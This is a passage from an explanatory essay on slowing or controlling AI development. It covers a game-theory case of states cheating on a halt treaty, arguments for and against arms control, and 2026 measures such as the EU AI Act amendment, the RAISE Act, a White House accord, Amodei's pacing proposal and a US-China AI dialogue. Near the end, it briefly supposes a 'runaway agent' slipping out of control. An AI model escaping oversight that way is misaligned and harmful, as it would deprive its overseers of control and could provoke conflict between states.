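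But suppose one state halts while the other continues in secret. With no rival to race, the cheating state can work more carefully and reduce the risk to 10 per cent. It can then expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, more than the 50 from an honest halt. If discovery would restart the race, cheating is still the better choice whenever the chance of discovery is below one half. So the treaty would collapse without good inspectors, even though it would benefit both states.

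An article on the national-security site War on the Rocks considers a limited agreement in which two states monitor each other to avoid surprises. Both would find it appealing if neither expected a short lead to bring a lasting monopoly. If a large lead might be decisive, the state in front would have no reason to join. States would therefore agree to monitoring most easily if Hanson was right that progress would be gradual. Agreement would be hardest if Yudkowsky was right that progress would be rapid, although states would then need monitoring most.

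Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the aim of arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which also makes rivals unwilling to hold back. A government that expects its rival to cheat may reasonably prefer to race. But it should count the risk of a catastrophe that hits both countries, which makes racing such a poor choice in the example.

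### Counterparts in 2026

Regulated development has come closest to becoming law, although in a much weaker form than Hibbard wanted, because neither the European Union's AI Act nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to build machines that care about everyone's happiness. The AI Act imposes duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed those duties until December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported, and added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery from 2 December 2026. The RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

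On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that also relies on self-governance. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The AAAI panel never proposed an auditor. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that rejects an auditor's findings risks only embarrassment.

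Some AI developers now want to slow down. In his list of writings, Hibbard notes with approval that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was advocating transparency in June 2025. Amodei went further in September 2026. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. A company can admit evaluators on its own but cannot set the industry's pace, and if one large developer refuses to slow down, the others have a reason to keep going.

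Amodei wants to control the speed of development, which is still far from relinquishment, Joy's proposal to end it. Aguirre, a physicist, is closer to Joy. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2023) argues that people should choose not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI at all, while keeping the narrower kinds. This would mean giving up less than Joy's proposal, which covered whole fields of knowledge, but inspectors would still have to tell a permitted system from a forbidden one.

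No government has adopted a general ceiling on computing power. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, which shows that governments can use the chip supply as a means of control, as Berglas expected. But the restrictions affect who gets the chips without limiting how many exist. They were meant to preserve an American lead, whereas Berglas wanted nobody to have such machines.

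Governments have not adopted the weapons treaty Hibbard proposed either. They began discussing lethal autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention in 2014 but had not agreed on a binding treaty by the start of 2026.

The United States and China have at least started to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. Unlike the kind of arms control Shulman discussed, it does not require either government to reveal its research or give up a lead. Days after the announcement, Trump promised that he would never "stifle" AI.
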